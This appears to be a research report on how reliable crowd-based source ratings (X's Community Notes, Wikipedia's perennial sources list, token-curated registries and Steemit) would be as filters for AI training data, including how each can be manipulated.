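Hiding a few notes does limited damage. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested what happens when some raters always vote dishonestly. Nobody knows how helpful a real note is, so they invented notes with a known helpfulness and viewpoint, generated ratings for them and ran X's published code on those ratings. They counted four kinds of error. The last column gives the error rates when 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes.

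| Error rate | What it measures | When everyone rates everything |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay unpublished | 1.3% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 2.7% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 0.5% |

In a filter, suppression corresponds to false exclusion and infiltration to false admission. All four rates are low, so the scoring model works well when it has complete information.

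Real contributors rate a tiny fraction of notes. The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, which covered less than 1% of the possible rater-note pairs. Even in mild conditions without dishonest raters, roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes stayed unpublished. Suppression passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency, while infiltration rarely exceeded 20%. Missing ratings therefore cause many false exclusions even without an attack, and a scheme for rating websites would have the same problem unless it concentrated its raters on a manageable number of sites.

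The researchers then added bad raters, who rated poor notes honestly but voted against notes that deserved publication. These raters did not coordinate. When they made up about 12% of all raters and always behaved this way, the only notes published were unhelpful ones.

The collapse is sudden because of the rule that removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. When there are few bad raters, the rule removes most of them. Once they make up around 12% of raters, they change the verdicts, so they no longer disagree with the verdicts often enough to be removed.

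A group that attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of them, and notes from the other side were unaffected. If raters were already polarised, or tended to choose notes by viewpoint, a group as small as 5% of raters could block 90% of the targeted notes.

### How realistic are the simulated raters?

Truong and colleagues' simulated data had about the same mix of "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings as X's, and about the same number of ratings per note and per person. But several combinations of simulation settings reproduce that mix equally well. The simulated bad raters could also tell exactly which notes deserved publication, whereas real ones would have to guess. And every simulated rater had a single fixed viewpoint, which is also an assumption of the scoring model. The researchers describe this as the most basic test the algorithm should pass, since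 real disagreements are more complicated.

The error rates can also exaggerate the harm. With no bad raters, 30% to 40% of published notes fell short of the helpfulness threshold, but most must have missed it narrowly, because published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. This small gap fits better with evidence from the real system, where medical professionals in a study cited by Laprevotte judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The damage was more serious when a quarter of raters coordinated against one side, whose published notes were then about 55% less helpful than they should have been.

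The cost of reaching these percentages also depends on the number of raters. X's data had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts. At Selvam and colleagues' figure of $3 per account per month, they would cost around $415,000 a month, which a government could afford but would have trouble concealing. A new website-rating scheme with 5,000 raters would be much more vulnerable, because 12% would be 600 accounts, costing $1,800 a month.

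An attacker might need fewer accounts if those accounts rated a lot. Truong and colleagues picked their bad raters at random, so most of them rated little. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of X's raters supply 80% of the ratings. They inferred each rater's political leaning from whose posts that person's ratings tended to defend, and found that the most active tenth were much more polarised than the rest.

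The researchers then reran X's scoring code without the most active raters. When they removed the top ten, out of about 1.3 million, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their helpful status, and 7,768 notes that raters had rejected also changed status. When they removed the top 10,000, about 0.8% of raters, the new set of rejected notes overlapped with the old one by only 69%. (The paper gives 0.007% instead of 0.8%, apparently because of an error in converting fractions to percentages.)

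The results show that a few very active raters have a lot of influence, but not that they coordinate or rate badly. Removing any large batch of ratings would change the status of some borderline notes, and the researchers did not compare their results with removing the same number of ratings at random. They also let the code rescore old notes that X would have locked after two weeks. Even so, the finding suggests an attacker could gain more by taking over a few well-established accounts than by opening many new ones.

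### What this means for a source filter

Suppose a developer admits only websites that score above 0.40. A site with 100 ratings and a score of 0.416 could be excluded after three hostile ratings, and a site with the same score but only ten ratings could be excluded after one. Commercial rivals, partisans and governments would have a reason to submit such ratings. Small sites would be the easiest targets and are the least likely to have readers who notice the exclusion and object.

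The developer could instead exclude only sites that score below −0.05. Pushing the same two sites out would then take 176 and 31 hostile ratings. But a hostile site would be admitted until enough people had rated it down, so anyone who can open new sites quickly, as the operators of the pro-Russian Pravda network do, could stay ahead of the raters without forging any approvals.

A sliding weight avoids some of this problem. Three hostile ratings would lower the first site's score from 0.416 to 0.396, and if its training weight were proportional to its score, that weight would fall by only about 5%. An attacker could still lower the score further, but each drop would require more ratings, and there would be no threshold at which a small drop removed the site altogether.

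Assigning sites to raters at random would help against both forging and hiding. X can use sampled ratings only as a check, because it needs to publish notes too quickly to wait for chosen contributors to respond. A website's reliability usually changes slowly, so a developer could wait for the assigned ratings and count only those. A group with 1% of the accounts would then supply about 1% of the ratings on any site, however much it cared about that site. The protection still depends on a large pool of raters, because a group could easily become much more than 1% of a small one.

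Changing the scoring rule often makes one kind of manipulation harder and another easier. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already displayed. The note must also still qualify after one more strongly hostile rating. When he added this rule to the core model, a single account could hide only 5.6% of displayed notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of undecided notes instead of 4.0%. A stricter version reduced this last figure from 17.7% to 11.9% but displayed fewer additional notes. The version by Goyal and colleagues, which gives raters different amounts of influence, weakens naive attacks, but an attacker who first built up a good record would probably keep more influence.

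Crowd ratings may be unsuitable in some countries. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, advises the company to leave out countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks, at least until data show that its safeguards work there. The board expects AI to make such networks easier to create and run. Meta can follow this advice by not launching the feature in a country, but an AI developer still needs text in that country's languages, so it would have to judge sites in those languages without crowd ratings.

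## How does Wikipedia rate sources, and how good are its ratings?

Wikipedia's editors rate whole publications, which is closer to what a source filter needs than a note on a single post. They argue in public about a source until someone judges what they have agreed on, and the perennial sources list records the outcome. Because they don't add up ratings as Community Notes does, a hostile group can't change a verdict just by voting.

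### From a dispute to a grade

A rating usually begins with a disagreement about whether a Wikipedia article may cite a source. If the disagreement recurs, editors take it to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum with searchable archives. There they can discuss the source informally or open a request for comment to put a set question to the wider community.

At the end of a request for comment, an experienced editor called the closer summarizes what the participants agreed on. The closer weighs their arguments instead of counting votes, so one person who documents a newspaper's fabrications should count for more than ten who say they dislike it. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, this summary normally stands until a newer request for comment overturns it, unless it is clearly out of date.

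| Grade | Meaning | Effect on editors |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors trust the source within its areas of expertise | They may normally cite it |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or trust it only in some circumstances | They decide case by case |
| Generally unreliable | Editors doubt it in most cases | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about a living person |
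| Deprecated | A request for comment has generally prohibited it | They may see a warning, which they can dismiss |
| Blacklisted | People have persistently abused it, usually by spamming links | Software blocks the edit |

The grades do not form a single scale from good to bad. Wikipedia blacklists sites mainly to stop spam, so the blacklisted sites include The Points Guy, which covers travel and credit cards, as well as Natural News, an anti-vaccine conspiracy site. A developer who converted the grades to the numbers 1 to 5 would treat the two as equally untrustworthy.

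A grade can also rest on very few opinions. A source generally qualifies for the list after one request for comment or two significant discussions, and a noticeboard discussion with the source's name in its heading needs only two participants to count as significant. In *Archive 11*, an archive of debates about the list, an editor complains that the list includes sources that fewer than five people discussed and that it has turned into a list of "approved and unapproved sources".

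### How the Anti-Defamation League lost part of its rating

The entry for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, shows the full process. In early 2024, the list rated the ADL generally reliable, following a 2020 request for comment. According to the entry, editors should attribute the ADL's labelling of people and organisations, and some editors considered the group biased on Israel and Palestine.

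In April 2024, editors reopened the question of the ADL's reliability, asking separately about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism, and its database of hate symbols. About 120 editors took part over two months, with views ranging from defending the ADL in every context to calling it "categorically unreliable". An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it.

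Wikipedia's editors now treat the ADL as generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including its overlap with antisemitism. They treat it as roughly reliable on antisemitism when Israel and Zionism are not involved, and as generally reliable on other subjects, such as American hate groups. They trust its hate symbol database on whether a symbol exists, but not on the symbol's history. The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected.

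A developer could not easily turn this into one number for the ADL's website, because editors accept some of its pages and reject others. To apply the grade as written, software would have to decide whether each page concerns the conflict, which people also disagree about.

Editors sometimes make procedural mistakes. In 2019, they deprecated a group of sites linked to Russian disinformation in Ukraine, and the television channel 112 Ukraine ended up on the blacklist with them. The following year, editors noticed that nobody had discussed the channel by name. They agreed that it was generally unreliable but not that it deserved deprecation, and they removed it from the blacklist. A developer who copied the blacklist before this correction would have included the channel by mistake.

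### How much of the web does the list cover?

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, put Wikipedia's list of rated sources at 880 domains in late 2025. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, counted 1,156 in May 2023. Counts vary with the method because one entry can cover dozens of sites.

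Either number is tiny compared with the number of sites in a web crawl. A list of 880 would cover only about one in 11,000 of the web's 10 million most important domains. Experts have rated more sites, but still only a small share. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which combines existing lists from researchers, journalists and civil society groups, covers 24,000 domains, or about one in 400 of them.

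The list has better coverage of the sources that Wikipedia uses, since 22.9% of English Wikipedia articles cite at least one listed site. But in Triedman and Mantzarlis's data, only about 16% of Wikipedia's citations went to sites graded reliable, unreliable or blacklisted, so most citations are to sites with no clear grade.

The sites missing from the list are not a random sample either. A site may be unlisted because it is so good that nobody doubts it, or because it is so bad that nobody tries to cite it. The list includes a warning not to infer anything from a source's absence.

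Software might fill some of the gaps. One model predicts a site's grade from how editors use it, including how long links to it survive in articles. In English, its macro F1 score is about 0.80 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and the macro version gives each category equal weight. Part of this success may be circular, because editors remove links faster once a site is on the list. The model may do worse on unlisted sites, which are the ones a developer would need it for.

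### Do experts agree with the grades?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings of news sites by fact-checkers, media organisations and researchers. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. No set covered every site, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically. They then calculated the single score that best summarised all the ratings. This score explained 68% of the variation in the ratings.

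They did not test Wikipedia's list, but some of the scores they published allow a rough comparison.

| Site | Experts' combined score (0 to 1) | Wikipedia's grade |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.86 | Generally reliable |
| *Washington Post* | 0.82 | Generally reliable |
| *The Guardian* | 0.75 | Generally reliable |
| MSNBC (now MS NOW) | 0.59 | Generally reliable |
| Fox News | 0.53 | Generally unreliable on politics and science |
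| Daily Caller | 0.47 | Deprecated |
| Daily Kos | 0.41 | Generally unreliable |
| Breitbart | 0.30 | Deprecated and blacklisted |
| Newsmax | 0.29 | Deprecated |
| Gateway Pundit | 0.11 | Deprecated |
| Infowars | 0.05 | Deprecated and blacklisted |
| Natural News | 0.00 | Blacklisted |

Editors and experts agree about the best and worst of these sites, but they agree less about those in the middle. MSNBC and Fox News are 0.06 apart on the experts' scale, and the cutoffs in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* would put both in a middle category called "questionable", but Wikipedia's editors put them two grades apart. Editors also give the right-wing Daily Caller a harsher grade than the left-wing Daily Kos, although its score from experts is slightly higher.

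Twelve sites that the researchers picked as examples can't establish a pattern. The comparison is also imperfect because the grade for Fox News covers two subjects, while the experts' score covers the whole site. Experts can also agree and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all six sets would remain in the combined score.

### What happens to citations after a source is listed?

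*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) tracked citations of deprecated and blacklisted sources in English articles from 2010 to 2020. These sources made up less than 1% of citations throughout, and their share fell after editors created a list of them in 2018. Editors took a median of 146 days to remove such a citation in the year before its source was listed, and 45 days in the year after. The proportion of articles citing at least one of these sources fell from 0.95% to 0.17%.

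This is good evidence that editors follow the list, but weak evidence that the list is right, because the researchers used the list itself to decide which citations were bad. They also checked an outside list of 791 false, misleading or satirical news sites. The share of articles citing at least one of those sites was 0.65% both before and after 2018, so editors seem to have cleaned up mainly the sources they had discussed. In the most-viewed articles, bad citations began to decline in 2016, so the list can't be the only cause.

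Grokipedia gives some idea of how an encyclopedia cites sources without the list. Elon Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with 885,279 articles written or adapted by AI. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared almost all of them with the Wikipedia articles with the same titles.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
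| Citations of "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations of blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations of sites that experts score at 0.6 or above | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but that could explain only a doubling in the share of articles that cite a blacklisted source, and the share was nine times as high. The AI had generally changed articles without Wikipedia's licence more than those with it, and the gap was widest among them. 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

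The drop in reliable citations is harder to interpret because Grokipedia cites more academic and government sites, and neither Wikipedia's list nor the experts' scores cover many of those. Citations to low-scoring sites are a fairer test. Sites that the experts score at 0.2 or below received three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. They made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was 12,522 citations, including 42 to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Wikipedia did not cite.

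The comparison can't isolate the effect of the list, because Grokipedia also lacks Wikipedia's human editors and many of its rules. Triedman, who works part-time for a branch of Wikimedia, did the study independently. In early 2026, Wikipedia's editors added Grokipedia to their list as a deprecated source.

### The trouble with one grade per site

Editors sometimes change a grade because the source has changed. They grade articles from the technology site CNET as generally reliable if they were published before October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought the site. They reached no consensus on articles from the next two years, and they grade those from November 2022 onward as generally unreliable because CNET began publishing AI-generated articles full of errors that month. To apply these grades, a filter would need to know when each article was published, which is not always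 clear from a crawled page.

A source can also lose its standing quickly. In February 2026, editors blacklisted archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, partly because it had altered some of those copies. They also began removing about 695,000 links to the site. Other grades go unexamined for years. As of 2024, the latest discussion behind Antiwar.com's grade was from 2011. The list marks most such grades as stale after four years, but its instructions are to assume that they still apply.

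Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reprint articles from better sources, such as the Associated Press. Wikipedia's editors judge a reprinted article by its original publisher, but a domain filter would remove it. This does little harm if the original is still in the corpus. But if developers removed duplicates first, the copy on the low-rated site might be the only one left when the filter ran. Developers could avoid this by applying the ratings before removing duplicates, as Olmo 3's developers did with their blocklist.

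Editors also ask a narrower question than a developer would: whether an encyclopedia may cite the source. They grade Wikipedia itself as generally unreliable because anyone can edit it. They give the same grade to arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, but make an exception for papers by established experts. Both sites are valuable training data, and a developer who removed every "generally unreliable" site would lose them along with the tabloids and conspiracy sites. Removing deprecated sites is safer, but editors deprecate some of those for reasons that matter little when choosing data for a language model.

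### Lists in other languages

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own rules. Baigutanova and colleagues found perennial sources lists in 12 of more than 300 editions, and editors were actively maintaining only six of those lists. The researchers compared four of the six, leaving out the Persian list, which had just 14 sources, and the French one, which had no explicit grades.

| Edition | Articles citing a site on the English list | Articles citing a site on its own list | Domains on its own list | Share of those also on the English list |
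|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 11.6% | 5.7% | 60 | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 11.5% | 10.0% | 211 | 17.5% |
| Swedish | 2.4% | 0.8% | 51 | 54.9% |
| English | 22.9% | 22.9% | 1,156 | 100% |

Wikipedia editors in different languages often disagree about sources. Russian and Armenian articles frequently cite the Russian news site lenta.ru, which English editors have blacklisted, and Chinese articles often cite the Communist Party tabloid huanqiu.com. These disagreements are a reason not to use the English list for every language, even though it covers more articles in each of the other three editions than that edition's own list does.

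Either group can be wrong, because English-speaking editors may misjudge publications that few of them can read, and local editors may have few independent outlets to choose from. Persian Wikipedia, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media. Filtering the Russian text with the English list would remove some propaganda, but also much of the ordinary news on the same sites. A developer would need advice from people who know the local press, and most editions have no list to consult.

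Bad citations also spread through translation. Among Uzbek articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source, 73% began as translations from another edition. The share was 58% in Hebrew but less than 5% in large editions such as Russian and German. A source that appears in twenty editions may therefore have been approved by only one group of editors, so developers should not count each edition as a separate endorsement.

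### The charge of political slant

In October 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. His letter, which appears in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, argues that bias in Wikipedia matters more now that every major language model has trained on the site. Cruz calls the bias "particularly evident" in the perennial sources list. He says editors rate MSNBC and CNN as generally reliable but not Fox News, and give the left-wing Southern Poverty Law Center the top grade but blacklist the conservative Heritage Foundation.

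Other critics have made similar comparisons. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* contrasts the right-leaning *New York Post*, which Wikipedia rates unreliable, with the left-leaning *New York Daily News*, which it rates reliable. It adds that Wikipedia gives the Chinese state outlets *China Daily* and Xinhua the milder rating of "no consensus".

Editors have also deprecated Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News, all on the left, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. They consider the *Wall Street Journal* and Britain's *Daily Telegraph* generally reliable, though the opinion pages of both lean right. These examples show that editors do not simply follow party lines, but not whether they apply the same standard to both sides.

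Wikipedia's defenders reply that a source can be biased and still reliable. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a government website, which may present only the official view but is a good source on what that view is. Most of these authors work for the Foundation, which they say does not exercise day-to-day editorial control. The Foundation gave a similar answer when editors downgraded the ADL. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* argues that conservative outlets get worse grades because many of them publish mainly commentary, not reporting.

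Some outside evidence supports this. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025) describes a study of NewsGuard, a commercial service that rates news sites. The researchers concluded that right-wing American sites score badly because many do not follow professional standards, not because NewsGuard treats them unfairly. NewsGuard has its own criteria and staff, though, so the result does not show that Wikipedia's editors are fair. One of the researchers also worked on Lin and colleagues' combined scores, so the two studies are not fully independent.

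Other evidence favours the critics. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, matched the news sources that Wikipedia cites to outside ratings of their politics and factual reliability. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), the average citation scored −0.51, according to PsyPost's *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning*. A preference for more reliable outlets did not explain the lean. But the study measured which sources editors cite, not how they grade them, and the lean could reflect which outlets produce the most reporting.

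Right-wing sites probably get lower grades on average mainly because more of them publish falsehoods. Editors may also be stricter with the right in borderline cases, as the grades for MSNBC and Fox News suggest. A direct test would be to check whether right-leaning sites get worse Wikipedia grades than left-leaning sites with the same expert score, using all the sites that have both. The data are public, but the test would miss any bias that editors and experts share.

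The dispute would matter more if developers used the list as a filter. The list now affects language models mainly through the sources behind Wikipedia's articles. As a filter, it would also determine whether the rest of a publication's work reached the models. To limit the effect of any slant, developers could remove only sites that both editors and experts rate very poorly. In the table of twelve sites, that would exclude Infowars and keep Fox News.

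### Coordinated editing and the ban on Larry Sanger

Cruz also alleges in his letter that a group of editors has worked together to push antisemitic material. The allegation comes from an ADL report, which 23 House members from both parties had raised with the Foundation in April 2025. Their letter (Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz, 2025) describes about 30 editors who made more than 1.5 million edits over a decade and allegedly distorted articles about Israel. That is about 14 edits a day per editor, so many of the edits were probably routine.

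Some evidence supports the charge. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of 15 elected editors, banned eight people from editing articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and five of them were on the ADL's list. But those five are a sixth of the people the ADL accused, and a ban does not by itself show that they coordinated. The ADL also had a grievance, because editors had downgraded it as a source the year before. The House members' letter is about the text of articles, not source grades, but the same editors could take part in discussions about sources.

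Wikipedia's main defence is its rule against canvassing, which means selectively inviting people who will take one's side in a discussion. In June 2026, Wikipedia blocked its co-founder, Larry Sanger, under this rule, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). He had asked his followers to help him start a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" and change Wikipedia's rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. Sanger has long argued that editors are biased against conservative and religious views, and Cruz's letter briefly quotes him on this.

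Britta Gustafson, a longtime editor, defended the ban in Techdirt's *Wikipedia stories*. She writes that the project itself broke no rules, and that Sanger's offences were recruiting supporters outside Wikipedia and not being there to build an encyclopedia. Critics can reasonably reply that a rule against recruiting helps whoever is already in the majority. The rule would also be much harder to enforce against a group that organised in a private chat than against Sanger, who recruited in public.

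Some grades are probably much harder to corrupt than others. Swinging a request for comment with 120 participants would be difficult, since new accounts stand out and the editor who closes the discussion can discount weak arguments. Changing the grade of a little-known source that only a few people have discussed would be much easier. A developer could therefore use only grades from well-attended requests for comment, but these would cover even fewer sites.

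In August 2025, Republicans James Comer and Nancy Mace of the House Oversight Committee demanded information from the Wikimedia Foundation about who Wikipedia's editors are. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) argued that Congress has no right to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Sanger wants to end anonymity for Wikipedia's most influential administrators. Real names would make it harder to run several accounts or hide paid editing, but they would also expose editors to retaliation from the governments and companies whose publications they rate. Editors who judge the most contested sources would be the most likely to quit.

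## Does staking money make curators honest?

People who rate badly on Wikipedia or Community Notes may lose influence or standing, but not money. In stake-weighted curation, the raters (usually called curators) back their votes with tokens that have a market price. Supporters expect this to make false votes expensive and fake accounts useless.

Weighting votes by tokens prevents people from gaining extra votes by opening fake accounts. Someone with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 votes whether the tokens sit in one account or a hundred. Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2018) note in *A Puff of Steem* that this can rule out Sybil attacks, which rely on fake accounts, on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record most tokens and where anyone can open accounts at almost no cost. An attacker has to buy or borrow tokens. It is less clear whether a false vote costs money, because that depends on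 who decides that the vote was false.

### How a token-curated registry works

Goldin's *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* sets out the standard design. Suppose a registry lists reliable websites, each token is worth $1, and the minimum deposit is 1,000 tokens.

1. A publisher applies by depositing 1,000 tokens, which stay locked for as long as the site is listed.
2. Any token holder who objects can challenge the application by depositing another 1,000 tokens. If nobody does so in time, the site joins the list without a vote.
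3. After a challenge, token holders vote for or against the site. They submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them only after voting closes, so that nobody can copy anyone else.
4. The losing side's 1,000 tokens go to the winners. The publisher or challenger who won takes a fixed share, say half, and the curators who voted with the majority divide the rest in proportion to the tokens they voted.

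Holders can also challenge a site that is already listed. They may need to, since a publisher could get a good site admitted and then fill it with junk, risking only the deposit.

Only tokens used to vote count, so a small share of the supply can decide the result when turnout is low. If the registry has 1,000,000 tokens and holders vote with 100,000 of them, a majority takes only 50,001 tokens, or about 5% of the supply. If all those holders opposed an outsider, the outsider would need 100,001 tokens to win, which would cost about $100,000 if buying them didn't raise the price. Goldin argues that an attacker who ruined the list would also ruin the value of their own tokens. But admitting only one bad site would do little damage to the price, and the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards.

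Turnout is likely to be low, since every token holder benefits from a better list but only the voters do the work. *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism* (2018) proposes rewarding voters with newly issued tokens. In its simulations, wealth shifted towards well-informed curators who voted often, but the simulations assumed that most voters were well informed.

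### Why voters are paid for matching the majority

Suppose curators vote 50,001 tokens against the site and 49,999 in favour. The majority shares 500 tokens from the publisher's deposit, so a curator who voted 100 tokens with the majority receives about one token. A curator who voted 100 tokens the other way neither gains nor loses anything. Later versions of the design fine the minority. With a 10% fine, the first curator would gain about 11 tokens and the second would lose 10.

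Neither calculation depends on the site's actual reliability. Entriken writes in *Token-Curated Registries, the Uses and Exploits* that the rules are "based only on the money and the votes". Voters lose money when they vote against the majority, whether or not their vote is truthful. Some prediction markets settle disputed bets with similar votes.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Token Curated Registries*, analysed the version with fines. They looked for Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where nobody can gain by changing only their own vote. They found that once someone has challenged a site, a vote with more than two voters has exactly two equilibria, one where everyone accepts the site and one where everyone rejects it, however good or bad the site is. A split vote is not an equilibrium, because anyone in the minority would do better by switching. The proof assumes that no single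 voter can change the result, so it doesn't cover a registry where one person holds most of the tokens.

Goldin relies on the token's price to make curators care about quality. A better list should attract more readers and then more applicants, who need tokens for their deposits. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari include this effect, and in their model all the voters are better off accepting a site that raises the price. But they point out that rational voters might still settle on rejecting it. Their model also assumes everyone already knows the site's exact quality, which a credibility rating is supposed to measure.

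The token price also gives small holders little incentive to keep bad sites out. Suppose a registry's tokens are worth $1 million in total, and admitting a bad site would reduce that by $1,000. A curator with 1% of the tokens would lose $10, and so would make a $40 profit by accepting a $50 bribe to admit the site.

A curator can profit from attacking a good site. In the example registry, a successful challenger wins 500 tokens. Someone who already holds 10,000 tokens gains more from that than from letting the site in, unless the site would raise the token's price by more than 5%, which few sites would. The challenger still needs the majority's support, but the majority also gets paid for a rejection.

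### When is it worth finding out the truth?

*When Can Token Curated Registries Actually Work?* compares voting in a registry to finding a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. That answer can be the truth or a common prejudice. For example, voters in adChain, a registry meant to help advertisers tell real publishers from fraudulent ones, rejected Facebook and the *New York Times*. According to the essay, they did so because they correctly guessed that most other voters disliked both. This is an anecdote, and the voters' motives are hard to verify, but a filter that used the list would have excluded the *New York Times*, which experts score at 0.86 out of 1.

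The essay also calculates when research is profitable. If ten curators with equal stakes split the $500 set aside for majority voters, each gets $50. A curator whose research predicts the majority's verdict 90% of the time can then expect to earn $45, while one who flips a coin can expect $25. Research is worthwhile only if it costs less than $20, which might pay for a quick look at a news site but not for checking a sample of its articles. If a common prejudice predicted the majority's verdict 95% of the time at no cost, curators would earn less by doing research than by following the prejudice, even if the research cost less than $20.

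Larger deposits would pay for more research, but publishers would have to provide the money. A $1,000 deposit from each of the 11,520 news sites in Lin and colleagues' set would total about $11.5 million. Many good publishers would not bother, since most reputable news sites already block at least one AI crawler. Propagandists and spammers would be more willing to pay for a place in a training corpus, so the registry might attract mostly the applicants it was meant to exclude.

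The essay concludes that registries are likely to work when good information is easy to get. Curators could probably agree on whether a newspaper still owns its web address, since anyone can look that up. Establishing whether the newspaper is reliable takes much longer.

Most registries also make bribery and retaliation easier by publishing each vote after the count. A briber can check that a curator voted as agreed, and a rejected publisher can see whom to punish. *Reputable List Curation from Decentralized Voting* (Crites, Maller and colleagues, 2020) presents a registry that hides individual votes. It cost about 12 cents per curator to run, and Crites and colleagues expected a later version with stronger security to cost no more than 24 cents. Hiding votes makes curators harder to pressure, but the registry still pays them for voting with the majority.

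### Do people with more tokens judge better?

Token weighting would make sense if the largest holders were also the best informed. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) tests this idea in a mathematical model. In the model, each voter gets a rough impression of an item's quality and submits a score, and the platform averages the scores, weighting each by the voter's tokens. A more accurate average makes the tokens more valuable, and voters have no outside reason to lie.

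Even under these favourable assumptions, token weighting generally discourages honest scores. A well-informed voter with few tokens has too little influence and can compensate by exaggerating. Voters can cancel out the faulty weighting completely, but only if all of them adjust their scores this way. If even one reports an honest opinion, the platform is generally better off giving everyone an equal vote.

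Unequal stakes can make a crowd's average rating less accurate. Suppose ten honest raters are equally well informed and make independent errors. If their ratings count equally, averaging reduces the variance of the error to 10% of one rater's. If one rater has 60% of the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is about 38% of one rater's, which is about what an equal vote among 2.6 people would give.

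Tsoukalas and Falk found that voters with more tokens generally put more effort into research, which gives some support to the idea that people with more at stake try harder. But these voters tried harder because they owned more of the platform, not because their votes counted more, so they would also do so if all votes were equal. Equal votes would let fake accounts back in, however, so a platform that can't identify its users has to accept either fake accounts or the flaw in token-weighted voting.

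Large holders may also have different interests from ordinary users. Han (2025), in *A Review of DAO Governance*, describes this as a source of weakness in organisations run by token votes. For example, a holder who owned a news site might gain more from getting the site listed than from keeping the list accurate.

### What happened on Steemit

Steemit is a blogging platform that has paid users in its own currency since 2016. Users have to lock up currency to give their votes weight, and withdrawing it takes 13 weeks. The platform ranks posts by the stake behind their votes. Authors receive 75% of what a post earns, and the voters share the other 25%. Voters don't forfeit any of their stake for a bad vote, so they lose money only if the currency falls in value.

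The reward formula favours people who vote early for posts that later become popular. Leaving aside some adjustments, a voter's share of the 25% is

share = (√(stake before the vote + voter's stake) − √(stake before the vote)) / √(total stake at the end)

If a post ends with 10,000 units of stake behind it, a voter with 100 units gets 10% of the voters' pool for voting first, but only 0.5% for voting last. Steemit reduces the reward for votes in the first half hour to discourage people from rushing to vote.

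*Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) studied 539 million actions by 1.12 million Steemit users up to August 2018. Voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared and again just after the half-hour penalty ended. Nobody can read and judge a post in six seconds, so many of the early voters, or their software, were probably betting on the author's popularity.

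The researchers also looked for votes that authors had bought. They flagged a currency transfer if its message contained only a link to the sender's recent post and the recipient then voted for that post within a week of its publication. These criteria matched 2.9 million of 18.2 million transfers, or 16.2%. The busiest recipient made 113,068 such trades and earned almost $1 million.

Many of the suspected bots rented their voting power from large holders, one of whom earned more than $1.5 million this way. Renting defeats the purpose of staking, because the account casting the vote doesn't own the currency that would lose value if the platform got worse. The large holders still risk that loss, but they evidently considered the rental income worth it.

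The 16.2% is a share of transfers, not of votes or money. It also depends on a pattern in the records, and would miss any sales arranged in another currency. Li and Palanisamy did not compare the quality of promoted posts with that of other posts, so their evidence shows that votes were widely for sale but not how much this worsened the ranking.

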